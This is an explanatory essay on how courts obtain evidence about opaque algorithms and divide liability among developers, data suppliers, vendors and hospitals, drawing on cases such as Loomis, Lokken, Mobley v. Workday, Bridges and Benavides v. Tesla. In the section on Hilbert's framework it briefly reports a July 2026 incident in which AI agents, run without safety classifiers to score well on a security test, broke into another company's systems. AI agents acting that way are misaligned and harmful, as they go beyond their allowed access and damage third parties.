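The court also cited coding errors in a rival program, STRmix, but its account is disputed. STRmix (2021) replied that some statements in the briefs were incorrect. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). In a brief in a later case, the State of New Jersey accused one of the experts of mischaracterising the errors. The finding about FST does not depend on this dispute.

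Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties disputed disclosure of the source code, and courts refused to order it in 21. Because the refusals came under several legal standards for scientific evidence, Cen and colleagues infer that the standard makes little difference, but the numbers are too small to support that. Under the *Frye* standard, which asks whether experts in the field generally accept a method, 1 court in 13 ordered disclosure. Under the *Daubert* standard, which directs the judge to consider whether the method is testable and how often it errs, 1 in 4 did. The refusals were also not independent, since many courts relied on earlier rulings, which the New Jersey judges called a "house of cards".

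In the three successful cases, all fairly recent, defendants could not get evidence about TrueAllele itself, so they pointed to errors that outside reviewers had found in comparable software. The evidence about one such program, FST, existed only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the program's disclosure.

### What carries over to neural networks

People wrote TrueAllele's rules, as they wrote the faulty step in FST, so a patient reader could find a mistake in the code. A deep neural network is different because its source code, like the digit reader's, does not show how it decides. A claimant who spends years fighting for that code may still lack the evidence he needs, which is a working copy of the model, the data used to train and test it, and the records of what people decided.

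The rest of the dispute over TrueAllele also applies to neural networks. A description of a method fits many different systems, just as the same documentation would fit ten triage classifiers trained with different seeds. Vendors of neural networks also write many of the studies of their own products and release new versions that nobody has studied. A single probability is hard to check too. If TrueAllele reports a ratio of a million for one suspect and one sample, there is no known true value to compare it with. Similarly, if the man's score of 0.31 was meant as a probability, his heart attack doesn't prove it wrong, because some patients with that score will be seriously ill even if the scores are accurate on average.

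Courts have sometimes accepted much less disclosure than a working copy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had considered COMPAS scores when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis could see his own answers and scores, and he asked how COMPAS weighted them and which population it compared him with. The state's supreme court held that he had no right to know. It relied partly on a study from New York, while acknowledging that nobody had completed such a study for Wisconsin. The court did require future reports with COMPAS scores to carry a written warning about the secrecy and the missing study, but the warning doesn't let a defendant check how the scores were produced. With a login, Loomis could have tested this without the source code by changing one answer at a time.

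The judge in the Houston case chose a different remedy. He declined to order the software company to disclose its secrets, but said that a public agency should not make high-stakes employment decisions with a secret algorithm that denies people due process. The school district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. This remedy would suit neural networks because a court can apply it without anyone explaining the model. However, it rests on constitutional limits on public bodies, so it would not help the man against a private hospital.

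### Choosing a claim that fits the evidence

The evidence a claimant can obtain depends partly on what they are trying to prove. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to deny them care after hospital stays. Their remaining claims are for breach of contract. The policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs have to show who made them but do not have to explain why the program gave a particular answer. UnitedHealth says nH Predict was only a guide.

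In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs most of what this claim requires. UnitedHealth had to produce documents on how the program works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. It also had to name the developers and hand over its internal AI review board's records. But Elkins refused access to the program's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs would need these materials early on if they had to prove that UnitedHealth built the program carelessly.

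Elkins also let the plaintiffs seek evidence from as far back as 2017. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict only in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. She cited a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. Such a comparison doesn't prove that the program caused the increase, but it requires no access to the model.

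According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the plaintiffs claim that the program has a 90 percent error rate and that UnitedHealth knows it. If that figure comes from denials reversed on appeal, it is weak evidence about denials that were not appealed, since the plaintiffs also say that only 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. These dates may be pushed back, because in the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, Elkins moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest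 of the schedule. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026).

The legal claim a person brings can make the necessary evidence harder to obtain, as in *Huskey v. State Farm*. Two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's automated tools subject Black customers' insurance claims to more scrutiny. They cite a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black customers were 39 percent more likely to have to send extra paperwork. Under American housing law, they need not prove that State Farm intended this, but they must connect the disparity to a particular policy or practice. State Farm replies that employees handle each insurance claim at their own discretion. To answer that, the homeowners need to know what each tool received and produced for each claim, and what the employee then did.

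The court divided discovery into phases and limited the first to identifying the tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, which confirmed that it had almost two dozen tools but contained no data on individual claims. It then argued that the court should decide on class certification immediately, on that record. The judge refused in June 2025 and ordered the second phase to proceed. That phase was still under way when Cen and colleagues described the case in 2026, and State Farm had not yet said whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias.

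### Keeping a copy of the model

Sometimes the evidence was never created or no longer exists. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho obtained nearly everything about the formula that had cut their care budgets, including its weights and training data, but the state had never tested the formula's accuracy. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case, Workday says it no longer has the dataset from an audit of its software.

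With a neural network, the most useful thing to keep is a snapshot, a copy of the exact version that made the decision. Without one, an expert cannot rerun the man's record with one field changed. If the vendor replaces the classifier every three months and his lawyer first writes to the hospital after eight months, the vendor may have released two or three newer versions by then. The current one might give him a score of 0.7, and the vendor could truthfully say that its product recognises his condition.

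Besides the parameters, the expert needs the code that turns what the nurse typed into numbers, the exact input, the cut-off, and software that can still run the model. Classifiers take up too little storage to excuse not keeping them. At four bytes per parameter, the digit reader takes up about 48 kilobytes, and a network with 500 million parameters takes up two gigabytes. Keeping an old version of a very large language model ready to use costs much more, because it needs specialised hardware.

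In *Benavides v. Tesla*, saved crash data let the plaintiffs show what Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had detected before the impact. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Florida while the driver was reaching for his phone. It hit two people beside a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. According to *The Washington Post* in August 2025, Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, until a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered traces of it from the car's computer. The traces showed that the car had sent a record to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash.

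In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The plaintiffs won without having to explain the network's parameters. No one can say how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict, since the jury also heard about Tesla's marketing and its warnings to drivers.

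### Explanations without a lawsuit

Some laws entitle people to an explanation before they sue, without first having to show that something went wrong. This could help people who need the explanation to show that.

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret,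 it must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides what she may see.

For the man with jaw pain, this right depends on whether the classifier or the nurse made the decision. The same court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. If the hospital's nurses nearly always follow the score, he has a good argument that producing it was an automated decision.

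Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids that difficulty. It covers harmful decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for triage of emergency patients, even when a person makes the final decision. The hospital would have to explain what part the classifier played and the main elements of the decision. But it could perhaps do so by saying that the nurse followed a score below 0.5, which the patient could have guessed. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before then.

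The United States has no similar general right, but lenders have long had to explain refusals of credit. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons, and may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons, including comparing the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Suppose she gets 10 points for income and 12 for length of employment. If people who barely passed average 18 and 14, she falls furthest short on income. If all applicants average 16 and 22, she falls furthest short on length of employment. The lender chooses the comparison group, and that choice affects the explanation just as the choice of reference patient did. Still, she receives a concrete claim that she can dispute, which the man in an American hospital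 would not receive.

### A test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges to use before trial. The judge first compares what each side has. A request for more access fails if the claimant could prove the claim without it, or could not prove the claim even with everything the company has.

In the second step the judge works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. In a hiring case this might be the ability to query the system, information on how the employer used it, and a sample of anonymised applications. Then the judge compares two ratios, and the request passes if

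$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{benefit of minimum access}}{\text{risk of minimum access}}$$

The benefit is what it would cost the claimant to obtain equivalent access some other way. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. In the third step, the company may offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert or a secure room, if it serves the claimant's purpose equally well and doesn't lower the ratio of benefit to risk. The company may even keep its secret and let the court draw an adverse inference, which is an assumption that the withheld evidence would have hurt the company.

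The test improves on current practice because a company cannot block access just by claiming a trade secret, which counts only as a risk to weigh. The test also ties access to the claim, as Elkins did in *Lokken*.

The ratio is the weakest part of the test. Suppose the minimum for the man is a login to a saved copy of the classifier, with a benefit of 200,000 dollars and a risk of 10,000. The minimum ratio is then 20. He also wants the vendor's test reports, which would add 60,000 to the benefit and 2,000 to the risk. His ratio is 260,000/12,000, or about 21.7, which is above the minimum, so he passes. Now suppose the vendor puts the login in a secure room, which reduces its risk to 1,000. The minimum ratio rises to 200, but his rises only to 260,000/3,000, or about 87, so he fails. He loses the reports only because the login became safer, even though the reports are as useful and as risky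 as before. A judge could avoid this by asking whether the extra benefit of the reports justifies their extra risk.

The cost of a substitute is also an odd measure of benefit. A large set of training data would be extremely expensive to replace, yet it might prove nothing about his case. An email in which an engineer objected to the cut-off might decide the case, and he would have no way to reproduce it.

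The first step can also make the process circular again, since the judge has to predict whether the vendor's files would prove the claim before anyone has seen them. Cen and colleagues mention a way around this in another context. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case about emails on old backup tapes, the court used a sample to estimate how useful the tapes would be as evidence before ordering large-scale restoration. A judge could similarly allow the man's expert to run 50 queries on the saved classifier, using records of heart patients with and without chest pain. If the scores fell sharply whenever chest pain was absent, the man would have a reason to request the vendor's tests.

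## How is responsibility divided among developers, data suppliers, vendors and deployers?

Suppose the man with jaw pain gets his 50 queries, and they show that the classifier scores heart patients without chest pain far too low. He now knows what is wrong with it, but not who should pay. Four parties were involved, and all of their defenses could be true. The hospital says it bought a tested product and followed the instructions. The vendor says its product only gives advice, and that the hospital chose to let nurses send patients home without asking a doctor. The developer says a network can only learn what is in its training records. The data supplier says it sold accurate copies of old records and did not know anyone would use them for triage.

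In the original case, the vendor trained the classifier itself. To separate the roles of developer and vendor, we assume from here on that a different company trained the network and that the vendor added the cut-off, the nurses' screen and the sales brochure.

### What each party controls and can know

The developer chooses the training objective, the network design and the tests. It is the only party that can easily retrain the network with another seed or other labels, so it can find out which patients' results depend on an arbitrary choice. It can't easily find out how a hospital will use the score. Shrestha notes in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* that under American product law, manufacturers have a duty to avoid defective designs and to warn of dangers they knew of or could reasonably have foreseen. Both duties suit the developer. An auditor would ask it for error rates by type of patient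 and the results of any alternative designs it tried.

The data supplier decides which hospitals and years the records come from and who labels them. It may know, for example, that one hospital rounded its blood pressure readings, which nobody else in the chain is likely to discover. It should describe the records accurately and report errors it finds later. An auditor could draw 200 records labelled "not urgent" and check them against the original charts. A negligence claim against the supplier would be hard to win, because a company that sells records for research may not foresee a discharged patient's heart attack. Shrestha counts the maker of a failed component as a manufacturer, but it is unsettled whether a set of records is a component.

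The vendor controls the instructions, marketing and updates, and hears from every customer. If 40 hospitals each have one missed heart attack a year, each may attribute it to chance, but a vendor that collects their reports would know about all 40. The vendor should pass on what it learns and claim no more for the product than the tests support. An auditor would compare the marketing claims with the developer's test results and read the customer complaints.

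The hospital decides whether to use the classifier, on which patients, and whether a nurse may overrule it. It is also the only party that sees what happens to patients after they go home. Clinicians must still take reasonable care when a machine assists them, and a careful hospital would test the classifier on its own patients and review the cases of those who return. An auditor would start by checking the log for how often nurses followed the classifier. If they had followed 4,990 of the last 5,000 scores, the hospital could hardly claim that the classifier was only one of several opinions they considered.

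Many failures happen where one party hands over to the next. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault when systems powered by AI put humans in danger?* describes four points of failure identified by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues. Developers may not tell buyers what a system's sensors cannot recognise. The software may not reflect the goal that people stated. Developers may skip tests that the system's purpose called for, and users may not hear about avoidable problems. The triage case could involve the second kind of failure, because the hospital wanted to know who could safely go home, but the developer trained the network to predict whom doctors had admitted.

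In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver supervising the car was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern, in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control.

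### A deployer that could not see the training data

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales rejected an excuse similar to one a hospital might make, that it can't check a product whose details the vendor keeps secret. The police had used live facial recognition in Cardiff to scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Public authorities in Britain must properly consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, and Ed Bridges, a campaigner who believed the cameras had scanned him, argued that the police had failed to do so.

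The supplier's witness said that details of the training data were commercially confidential, and Bridges's expert said that without them he could not tell whether this particular system was biased. The court accepted that a company may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that this did not excuse the police from their own duty, which they could not delegate. The police had never tried to check, directly or through independent testing, that the software had no unacceptable bias. An officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this was not enough, since people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

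The police recorded 188 alerts for men, of which 124 were wrong, and 102 for women, of which 84 were wrong. Nobody could tell from these figures whether the system was biased, because nobody knew how many men and women the cameras had scanned. If they had scanned 50,000 of each, the rate of false alerts would have been 0.25 percent for men and 0.17 percent for women. With 50,000 men and 10,000 women, the women's rate would have been 0.84 percent. The police deleted unmatched faces almost at once to protect privacy. The court accepted that they could not have kept this information, but the software still needed testing in some other way.

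Such testing proved possible without the training data. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a system that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were using. It found no significant difference by race or sex at the recommended match setting, but significantly more false matches for Black people at a lower one. Because the police choose the setting, they remain partly responsible for bias even if the vendor built the software well.

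The court held that the police had failed to check whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased, and it didn't award Bridges compensation. A public hospital in Britain would owe the same duty for its triage classifier, but a private American hospital would not. A jury could still decide that a careful hospital would have tested the product first.

### Can a vendor be its customers' agent?

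*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the vendor's side of the same relationship. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

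American discrimination statutes apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and a late-night rejection made it plausible that software had performed it. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés, because under the statutes and earlier cases, liability depends on which function the employer delegated, not on how the agent performs it.

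She also tested Workday's argument on a hypothetical in which a vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use the tool don't know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer must know what is happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, nobody would be liable in that case. In the triage chain, too, the party that knows about a defect is often not the party that makes the decision.

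The agent theory also suits opaque models because it requires an applicant to show what job the software did for the employer, which he can do without explaining the network. He must still prove discrimination. According to The Spokesman-Review, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that harm one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

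Lin decided only whether the complaint made a plausible claim, assuming that the facts in it were true, as judges do when a defendant asks for dismissal at this stage. Lin has not found that employers delegated hiring to Workday or that the tools discriminated. Some accounts overstate the decision. The headline in Fox, Chambers and Hackerott (2024), in *OFCCP Week In Review*, was that the court "held" Workday "was" an agent. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites the case as one where a company "was held liable as a principal". The court has not held anyone liable, and in Mobley's theory Workday is the agent and the employers are the principals.

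Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Judge Lin conditionally certified the age claim in May 2025, which allowed other applicants to join it. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she let most of the claims under California law proceed, though Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. According to HR Dive, Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact.

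Lin must now decide whether the applicants can sue as a group. According to Duane Morris's description of their motion, they argue that Workday applied the same screening design across its customers, so one answer would apply to everyone. Workday asked her to refuse on 10 November 2026, arguing that the applicants cannot show that the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Workday also says that each customer configures the platform differently and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Lin plans a hearing for March 2027.

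A vendor that can point to its customers' settings shifts responsibility towards the employers. It also makes a joint claim harder, so each applicant may have to find out alone how each employer had set up the software. The agent theory would not apply directly to the negligence claim by the man with jaw pain, because it rests on the wording of discrimination statutes.

### Hilbert's five layers

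Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits about social media algorithms, thinks responsibility is easier to divide than it looks. He argues that somebody must specify an objective, such as the digit reader's cost function, before training can begin, and that people then choose the data, the setting and the safeguards. He concludes that even an output nobody intended is a composite of human intentions, which can be sorted into layers.

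| Layer | What people decide | Who decides, according to Hilbert | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What training rewards or penalises | Investor, developer | Predict the label "urgent" with the lowest average error |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, network design, later refinement | Developer | Use old records; train once, with one seed |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, audience, safeguards, warnings | Provider, deployer | Sell it for triage; cut-off of 0.5; nurses may discharge |
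| 3. User interaction | The particular input | End user | The nurse types in jaw and back pain |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | User, operator | Somebody reviews patients who come back |

Those at layers 0 and 1 are responsible for the system's general tendencies and known weaknesses. Those at layer 2 are responsible for the choice of application and its safeguards, and those at layers 3 and 4 for how they used the system and whether they reacted to signs of failure.

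At each layer, a court would consider attribution, causation and apportionment. For attribution, it would ask whether the choice was the party's own and how closely the party intended or foresaw the result. For causation, it would ask whether the choice led to the harm, whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. It would then use those answers to decide the party's share of the responsibility. If the contributions can't be separated, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties.

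Hilbert uses dice to explain how responsibility weakens without disappearing. The maker of a die that can only land on one face intends that result. The maker of a fair die intends only the six possibilities, but is still responsible for what they include. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the maker knew this could happen, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who rolls the die. In this analogy, a neural network is a die with an enormous number of faces. Hilbert says the chain of intention would break only if a system could replace its objective with one not derived from any human goal, and that no existing system can do this.

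The framework works best when someone has removed a safeguard. Hilbert's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Nobody told the agents to do that, but people had told them to score well on a security test and had chosen to run them with safety classifiers switched off.

The triage case is a harder test because every classifier has a human-chosen objective, even in the version where all four parties took every reasonable precaution. The objective shows that someone acted, and all five rows of the table would still have names in them. Attribution identifies who took part, but to separate the careless from the careful, a court has to ask what each party knew or should have known. Hilbert says this too, but then ordinary negligence law settles the question, rather than the fact that machine learning needs an objective.

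The training target may also not have caused the error. Obermeyer and colleagues could blame the hospital algorithm's target, cost, because they trained models on other targets and saw the result change. The developer in the triage case would need a similar experiment. If it retrained the network to predict heart attacks within 30 days and the man still scored 0.31, the choice of target did not cause his injury.

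In the random seed example, whether the developer's choice harmed the man depends on which alternative a court considers. Seven of the ten equally accurate versions would have sent him home. The developer did not choose the man's score, but did choose to train the model once and sell the result. If a reasonable developer would have trained ten versions and followed the majority, the man would still have gone home, so training only once did not harm him. If a reasonable developer would have sent every patient on whom the versions disagreed to a doctor, the man would have stayed. Hilbert's second question is about reasonable alternatives, but it does not settle which of these two was reasonable.

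No scale exists for apportioning responsibility. In the earlier example, the data supplier mislabelled records and the vendor discarded others. Each mistake had the same effect on the man's score, which suggests equal shares. But Hilbert also wants the shares to reflect how much each party foresaw. If the supplier made a typing error and the vendor knew what it was discarding, the vendor's share should be larger, but the framework provides no way to decide whether that means 60 percent or 95. Courts accept this imprecision. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put Tesla's share at one-third, which nobody could derive from a formula.

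Hilbert's table has no row for the data supplier. It makes the developer responsible for the choice of data, which is fair if the developer picked bad records but not if it paid for good ones and received bad ones. The supplier appears only in his list of four remaining problems: chains of several companies, proving a case against an opaque model, harms that emerge after deployment, and the slowness of lawsuits. For the first, he suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor pays a share and must prove any claim that its share is small. This would leave the argument about shares to the companies, which have the evidence, rather than to the patient.

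### Whom do lay jurors blame?

In an American malpractice case, a jury may decide whether the clinician acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories and judged whether the physician had acted reasonably. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient.

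When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice and provided standard care did not gain similar protection. Following the AI's advice therefore seems to have mattered about as much as following standard practice. The researchers concluded that the threat of lawsuits is unlikely to discourage doctors from using such tools.

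Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, looked at missed diagnoses. About 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The percentages who sided with the patient were:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist worked without AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed it | 50.0 | 63.5 |
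| AI found it | 72.9 | 78.7 |

The radiologist got little protection when an AI had made the same mistake, and the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. The radiologist was judged much more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for making the mistake without one. Participants tended to be more lenient when they were told how often the system was wrong.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if jurors penalise clinicians for overruling a machine more than they reward them for following it. The nurse in the triage case followed a score of 0.31, so on Bernstein's figures she could expect jurors to judge her roughly as if she had sent the man home on her own. If the classifier had scored him at 0.6 and she had sent him home anyway, they would probably judge her much more harshly. A nurse who knows this has good reason to follow every high score, including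 false alarms, and if she does, the hospital cannot rely on her as an independent check.

Both experiments used short written stories and collected individual answers online, whereas real jurors hear experts and the judge's instructions and deliberate together. The participants also judged only the clinician. *Public vs Physician Views of Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Khullar, Casalino and colleagues, 2021) covers the whole chain. If care involving AI went wrong, 66 percent of the public thought the physician should be liable and 33 percent thought the vendor should be. Physicians also named the physician more often than the vendor, by 57 percent to 44 percent.

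### Contracts that move the cost

Companies in the chain usually divide some of the responsibility in advance by contract. These contracts may include indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, and caps on how much one party can claim from the other. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024), in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, mention indemnities that shift liability from a manufacturer to the developer that supplied it. They also note that the stronger party often offers its contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. A small hospital that buys from a large vendor may have no real chance to negotiate.

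Suppose a court sets the man's damages at 600,000 dollars and assigns 40 percent of the responsibility to the hospital, 30 percent to the developer, 20 percent to the vendor and 10 percent to the data supplier. The developer is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the man receives 420,000 dollars. Under joint and several liability, he can collect all 600,000 from the hospital, which then recovers 120,000 from the vendor and 60,000 from the supplier, so it pays 420,000 in the end. If the hospital's contract caps all claims against the vendor at one year's fee of 50,000, the hospital pays 490,000 instead, and the man still receives 600,000.

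The patient never signed that contract, so it cannot take away his claim against the vendor. The hospital could ask patients to sign a waiver instead, but in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required on admission, because people who need treatment are in no position to bargain. European product liability law goes further and bars any contract term that limits a producer's liability to an injured person.

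A disclaimer can still serve as evidence in a patient's case. If the vendor's contract says that a doctor must review every patient with a score below 0.5, and the hospital let nurses decide alone, the clause is evidence that the hospital ignored a warning. The clause will help the vendor less if the vendor's brochure promised shorter waits because nurses would no longer need to call a doctor.

Contracts can also require the parties to keep records and share information. The hospital could require the vendor to keep a copy of every version and report complaints from other customers, and the vendor could require the hospital to tell it about patients who return. These duties may be more useful to a future patient than an indemnity, which only determines who pays after a heart attack, because reporting might prevent the next one.

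### Changes after the sale

American product liability depends mainly on the condition of a product when it left the manufacturer. Shrestha describes decisions under New York law in which a manufacturer escaped liability because somebody had substantially altered the product afterwards and the alteration caused the injury. If a user disables a safety feature, the manufacturer will probably not be liable even if it could have foreseen the change. The Tempe crash shows why this rule is attractive. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled that system whenever its own software was driving.

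Altering a classifier may mean changing only a single number. Suppose the vendor had shipped the classifier with a cut-off of 0.3, and the hospital had raised it to 0.5 because too many patients were waiting. The man's score of 0.31 would have kept him in hospital under the original setting, so the hospital's change caused his discharge. But if the cut-off had originally been 0.5 and the hospital had raised it to 0.6, he would have gone home either way, and the vendor could not blame the alteration.

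Retraining is harder to assess. If the hospital trained the network further on its own patients, every parameter may have changed slightly, and no one could tell by inspection whose work produced the 0.31. If somebody kept the original version, an expert could run the man's record through both. A score of 0.58 from the original would suggest that the hospital was responsible, while 0.33 would suggest that the developer was, because the man would have been sent home under its version too.

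Under the European Union's AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes over the duties of the provider, the Act's term for the company that places a system on the market. These regulatory duties do not by themselves determine who pays compensation. The rule also gives hospitals a reason to leave a faulty classifier uncorrected, since correcting it might make them responsible for the whole system.

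A classifier can become less accurate when the patients change, even if the classifier itself does not. For example, a nearby clinic closes, older people with unusual symptoms start coming to the emergency department, and a network that worked well two years ago begins to miss more of them. The product may have had no defect when it was sold. Hilbert's layer 4 covers this situation with a continuing duty to monitor and respond. The hospital can notice the misses, but the developer is the one who can retrain the network, so the duty is of little use unless they have agreed who reports problems to whom.

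## Can records and a standard of care replace tracing?

A court can use contracts and emails to establish whether the hospital and the developer had agreed who would report missed heart attacks, even if nobody can explain the network's score of 0.31. Several proposals for dealing with opaque models extend this approach to everything else people did before and during a system's use. A court or auditor would look at how they chose the training records, what they tested and how they reacted to complaints, and compare this with what a careful organisation would have done.

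### A standard of practice for people who build models

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people who call a system inscrutable overlook the decision to use it. Before a system is put to use, somebody decides that it is good enough for the job, and a court can ask for the reasons for that decision whether or not it can follow the system's arithmetic. In his example, it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular online advertisement, but advertising companies know why they keep paying for the system, because they measure how often people click. He would have policymakers require developers to disclose their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for thinking the system adequate, rather than explain every output. He calls it malpractice to put an inadequate system to use.

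He compares this with medicine, where nobody can foresee the outcome of every treatment but doctors still have to meet a standard of care. The comparison is weak in one respect, because developers lack the generations of shared practice that a doctor can draw on when testifying about jaw pain. They have no settled practice on, for example, how many random seeds to try before selling a triage classifier.

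Courts don't have to wait for a profession to agree, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners did not supply radios. The judge, Learned Hand, later put the test as a comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party must take a precaution if

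$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ the loss.

Suppose 40 hospitals use the triage classifier, and each misses one heart attack a year, at a loss of 600,000 dollars. Suppose also that testing the classifier on heart patients without chest pain, and fixing the problems found, would have prevented 43.2 percent of these losses, as calculated earlier. This would have saved about 10.4 million dollars a year. A vendor that skipped this precaution to save 50,000 dollars was careless, and its test plan is enough to prove it.

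But this doesn't win the man's case, because 43.2 percent is still too low to prove causation in many courts. Records are much better evidence of carelessness than of what it caused.

### What the documents contain

Developers already have templates for such records. A datasheet describes why and how somebody collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card lists a trained model's recommended uses, main performance figures and known ethical problems. In the triage case, the datasheet should mention that one hospital rounded its blood pressure readings, and the model card should give the error rate for patients without chest pain. Neither document is designed to explain why the developer trained the network to predict past admissions.

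A Reward Report is. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into six parts:

- System details: who runs the system, over what period, and whom to contact.
- Optimisation intent: what the designers want the system to achieve, why they use machine learning for it, which measures they watch but leave out of the objective, and how similar systems have gone wrong.
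- Institutional interface: whom the system affects, and how they can contest a decision.
- Implementation: how the designers built the objective, where the data come from, how often they retrain, and any small engineering trick with a surprisingly large effect.
- Evaluation: what they tested before release, and how far those tests predict behaviour in use.
- Maintenance: when they will next review the report, which events trigger an earlier review, and a changelog of what they changed and why.

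A trigger can be a measurement that crosses a limit, or a demand for an audit from a group the designers have empowered to make one. The triage vendor could commit to reopening its report if more than 2 in 1,000 discharged patients had a heart attack within a month.

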